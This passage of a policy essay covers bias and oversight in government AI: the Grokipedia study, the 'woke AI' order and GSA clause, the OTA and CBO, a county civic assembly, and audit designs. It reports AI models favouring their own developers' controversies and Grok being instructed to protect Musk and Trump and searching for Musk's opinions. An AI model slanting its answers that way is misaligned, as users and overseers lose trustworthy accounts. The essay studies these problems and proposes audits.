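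Suspicion of an owner can also go too far. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared 1,614 politicians' biographies in Wikipedia and in xAI's encyclopedia. An automated classifier estimated how conservative or liberal the author of each sentence seemed. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the average shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was

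shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

where positive numbers are to the right and ideology runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. A conservative at 0.5 would get a biography 0.18 further right, and a liberal at −0.5 one 0.05 further left.

Grokipedia therefore exaggerates politicians' ideology more than it favours one party. Koch and Posztos also compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's campaign group had spent heavily with 31 in similar races where it hadn't, and found no significant extra shift. The groups are small, and the classifier can't distinguish supporting a politician's views from describing them, but critics who assume that Musk tilts everything towards his candidates would still need better evidence.

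For oversight, a model's bias towards its developer may be a bigger problem than its party-political bias. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own developers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies. The study found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale where 1 is total favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15. The study doesn't show whether any company intended this. Nobody could see a bias of this size in a single answer, so a committee investigating a contract with an AI company should not rely on that company's model to summarise the evidence.

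### The order against "woke AI"

The United States government has tried to require neutrality in the AI it buys. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which covers only language models bought by federal agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then wrote a contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version.

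| | Order, July 2025 | OMB guidance, December 2025 | GSA clause, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth-seeking | Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and science first, and admit uncertainty | Same | Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
| Neutrality | No manipulating answers to suit "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and no hidden partisan judgements | Same, but without naming DEI | Most of this wording is gone, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
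| Evidence from vendors | Instructions, specifications, test results or similar documents | At least a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers | Documents and test methods on request |
| Penalty | Vendor pays the cost of removing a model that breaks the rules, after time to fix it | Agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix the problem | Government can suspend use at any time, and the vendor's removal costs have a cap |

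The order's truth-seeking principle is close to accuracy. Its neutrality principle only bans developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements that the user can't readily see. A model with an openly declared lean could therefore comply, and so perhaps could one that picked up a lean from its training text by accident. The order is written as if truth and neutrality were always compatible, and it gives no guidance for cases where one party sees an accurate answer as partisan.

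Supporters of the order argue that ideology can make a model inaccurate. Their main example is an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. A government can reasonably refuse to buy such a tool. Supporters also expect the order to increase trust, and the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which explains how the department's buyers can comply, links neutral AI to public trust and institutional credibility.

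That benefit is doubtful for Democrats. The order names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and describes it as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many Democrats think these concepts describe real problems, so they are unlikely to accept the administration that issued the order as a judge of neutrality. The OMB left DEI out of the principles, which makes the rule's wording more even-handed, but the same administration still decides what counts as ideological.

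Technology companies and civil liberties groups had more practical objections. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports complaints from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia about the June draft of the clause. After the final version appeared, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language, which she considered technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label any content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with its developer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still pressure a vendor, but says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the shorter clause leaves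 less opportunity for political abuse.

The OMB guidance is also vague in the way McSherry describes. Agencies can ask for the results of bias tests, including the paired prompts that developers already use, but the guidance sets no passing score, so two agencies could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Vendors give their documents to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require anyone to publish them. An opposition party that wanted to know how a department had judged its chatbot would have to rely on the department's own account.

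The rules are now in force. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the GSA clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, though formal rulemaking is still to come. The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). On 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates and reminded them that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The OMB guidance expires in December 2027 unless the OMB director extends it.

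A good test of any such rule is whether its supporters would accept it if their opponents were enforcing it. A Democratic president who inherited the GSA clause could also suspend a model at any time and decide for herself which content was ideological. Republicans who would object to that have a reason to want an independent tester now.

### Why one congressional office survived

In the early 1970s Congress added two offices to the expert bodies that already served both parties. Only one of those two offices is still open.

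| | Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | Congressional Budget Office (CBO) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Created | 1972 | 1974 |
| Who controls it | A board of six Democrats and six Republicans | A director jointly appointed by the leaders of the House and Senate |
| Power to decide policy | None | None |
| Main work | Long studies of new technologies | Budget forecasts and cost estimates for bills |
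| Alternatives | Other congressional agencies, the National Academies, universities | Mainly the president's own budget office |
| What happened | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 | Still operating |

The OTA had the stronger guarantee of balance. Its last *Annual Report to the Congress* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996) calls the evenly divided board a unique and vital part of the office. Committee chairs usually requested the studies, and the board approved them. About 200 staff produced around 750 publications in just over two decades, and many readers found them balanced and authoritative.

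The board didn't prevent accusations of bias, and it couldn't protect the budget, which an ordinary majority in Congress controlled. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists complaints that some reports seemed biased, that reports took too long for the pace of legislation, and that the office served only a narrow group of members. The central argument for closing the office in 1995 was that other bodies could do the same work. Money can't have been the whole reason, since the office cost only $22 million a year, and the Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the saving largely symbolic. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget included nothing.

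The CBO has faced harsher attacks. In 2017 it estimated that a Republican health bill would save the government $337 billion, but Democrats cited its other findings to oppose the bill. Paul Ryan, the Republican speaker, praised the savings, but his party's health secretary called the estimates "not believable", and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker, wanted to abolish the office, as Good Authority recounts. Conservative critics were still accusing it of inaccuracy and bias in 2025, according to *How a ‘Nonpartisan’ Government Budget Office May Be Misleading Lawmakers on Spending* (O’Rourke, 2025).

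The CBO has most likely survived because Congress needs it. Brookings' speech *40th anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office* makes this argument and compares the CBO with the OTA, which closed despite support from both parties. Without the CBO, members of Congress would depend on the president's figures. The Monkey Cage's *The Trump administration detests the Congressional Budget Office* (2017) points out that this matters even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because the two still fight over budgets.

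A party also has to think about its next spell in opposition. Suppose it expects to hold the presidency for a share p of the time. A watchdog costs it c in embarrassment for each year in power and is worth b for each year out of power. The party gains from keeping the watchdog if

(1 − p)b > pc

With b = 3 and c = 2, the party should keep the watchdog unless it expects to be in power more than 60% of the time. If other sources could supply most of the same information, b might fall to 1, and the party should then close the watchdog if it expects to be in power more than a third of the time. On this account, the OTA was vulnerable because members thought they could replace it. The Republicans closed it even though they faced a Democratic president and so had some use for advice independent of the executive.

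Two offices are too few to prove which features matter, but they rule out some simple answers. Neither the OTA nor the CBO could decide policy, so that limit can't explain why only the CBO survived, though it may have helped both gain acceptance. Equal representation of the parties was not enough to save the OTA, and the CBO has managed without it. The CBO's director needs the support of leaders in both chambers, but one party can control both.

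The CBO's own behaviour probably helped too. In a summary of the scholar Philip Joyce's work, Brookings (2016) credits the first director, Alice Rivlin, with hiring skilled staff and refusing to recommend policies. The office also criticised presidents' overly optimistic projections early on, which gave it a reputation for objectivity. Anyone can later compare a deficit forecast with the actual deficit, whereas a study of how a technology might affect society is much harder to check. Nobody can check the estimated cost of a rejected bill this way, though.

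The CBO also shows that a watchdog can survive without the governing party's trust, since that party can call it corrupt and still keep it. An AI tool might last in the same way if each party valued it in opposition, even if neither liked its findings while in power.

### Rules written by residents

Official AI tools also need rules, and in spring 2026 a civic assembly of residents in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, wrote some for their own government. Two county councillors, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, sponsored the assembly. The county's denser areas lean Democratic and its rural areas lean Republican, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. The organisers, a non-profit called Civic Genius, posted 15,000 letters and selected 40 people, as Barrett and Greene report. KNKX counted 29 at the assembly. Participants met over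 three weekends for $500 each, heard from experts and voted anonymously on their phones.

Each recommendation needed 80% support, and 35 passed. These included having humans make all final decisions and having staff disclose when AI had helped to answer an email. The residents also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, community members and county employees. One participant hoped the board would classify each AI system by risk and plan its audits. A proposal that the county use AI to help employees and not to replace whole departments got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 people voted.

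An 80% threshold protects a political minority. Suppose 17 of the 29 members belonged to one camp and 12 to the other. Under simple majority rule, the larger camp could pass anything on its own. Under the 80% rule, a proposal needs 24 votes, so at least seven would have to come from the smaller camp. But any six members can block a proposal, including one that most supporters of both parties favour.

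The assembly showed that people with opposed views on AI can agree on detailed rules for it. Some participants arrived wanting the county to use no AI, and others used it daily at work. But the published results don't compare Republicans with Democrats, and a disagreement about AI isn't the same as a disagreement between parties. One member, a teacher, hoped the process could help form "a baseline of trust". To find out whether it did, researchers would have to ask residents of both parties who didn't take part.

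The county also kept a good deal of control. The recommendations are advisory, and facilitators steered discussion away from the environmental effects of data centres, though they eventually let some participants add an appendix on the subject. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* asks whether deliberation can provide genuine oversight of the organisation that commissioned it. The question was about consultations run by AI companies, but it applies to governments too, although voters can at least remove county councillors who ignore the recommendations.

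### Audits that both parties can check

One group at the assembly proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%. Others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Either rule would need larger audits than a county might expect. If auditors found 10 errors in 100 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5.5% to 17.4%, so the audit couldn't show whether the system met the 15% limit. With 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, the range would narrow to 8.3%–12.0%.

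An overall error rate can also hide that an AI misreads one side more often than the other. Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 comments on a housing plan, 600 from supporters and 400 from opponents. It misclassifies 2% of the supporters' comments and 20% of the opponents', for a total of 92 errors, or 9.2%. The system would stay under the 15% limit despite misreading a fifth of the opponents' comments. Auditors should therefore report error rates separately for each side.

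An audit panel with members from both parties would be modeled on the OTA's board. In experiments, people on both sides of an issue have rated the same AI answers for fairness, but that is much easier than auditing a working system, and the proposal remains largely untested in government. An evenly split panel could also deadlock, or compromise on an answer midway between the parties' positions when the records clearly support one of them. To reduce this risk, each party could choose half of the test documents, and the panel could agree on the correct classifications before seeing the AI's. If it couldn't agree on a document, it should publish the disagreement and leave that document out of the error rate.

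Keeping a log of the AI's instructions and sources is a cheaper safeguard, and two incidents with Grok show how it could help. Users found the instruction protecting Musk and Trump because they could read it. Published instructions alone would not have exposed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, but a log of its sources would have. Neither log reliably shows what a developer changed in training. A useful log for a public body would include the exact model version, its instructions, the documents it read, its first draft and any changes staff made.

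Comparing several developers' models would help with biases that logs miss, such as the favouritism that Finke and Casper found. If three models each made mistakes 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because models trained on similar text share some errors. Disagreement between models is still an easily obtained sign that a person should read the original document. Officials should choose the models and the rule for settling disagreements in advance, or each party will quote the model that supports it.

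Certification would let a small council rely on someone else's tests. Weinberg reports that AI tools for democratic deliberation have no established international standard, although election technology has international monitoring norms. He proposes that independent testers check whether a summariser preserves dissenting and uncommon views about as well as human summarisers do, and that public bodies refuse to use any tool that fails. This would be a good test because failing to preserve those views is the error most likely to anger the losing side.

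A certificate would soon go out of date, since a new model version can behave quite differently. The GSA clause requires contractors to report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful, and that report could trigger a new test. But this relies on the vendor to notice and admit the problem, so testers should also repeat the tests on a fixed schedule.

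If the executive appoints the testers who certify an AI system, the opposition has little reason to believe them. Weinberg suggests that international bodies such as the OECD could set the standards, which would prevent any one country's governing party from controlling them. But people who distrust established institutions, as many opponents of vaccine notes on X seem to, may trust an international body even less than a national one.

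The CBO's history suggests giving the opposition the same tool as a further safeguard. If a department used AI to search its records or summarise complaints, members of the minority party could have the right to put their own questions to the same model, with the same documents, and publish the results. Privacy rules would limit which records they could see, and they would no doubt choose questions that embarrassed the government. But the governing party would have a reason to leave the system in place, because it could do the same after losing an election.
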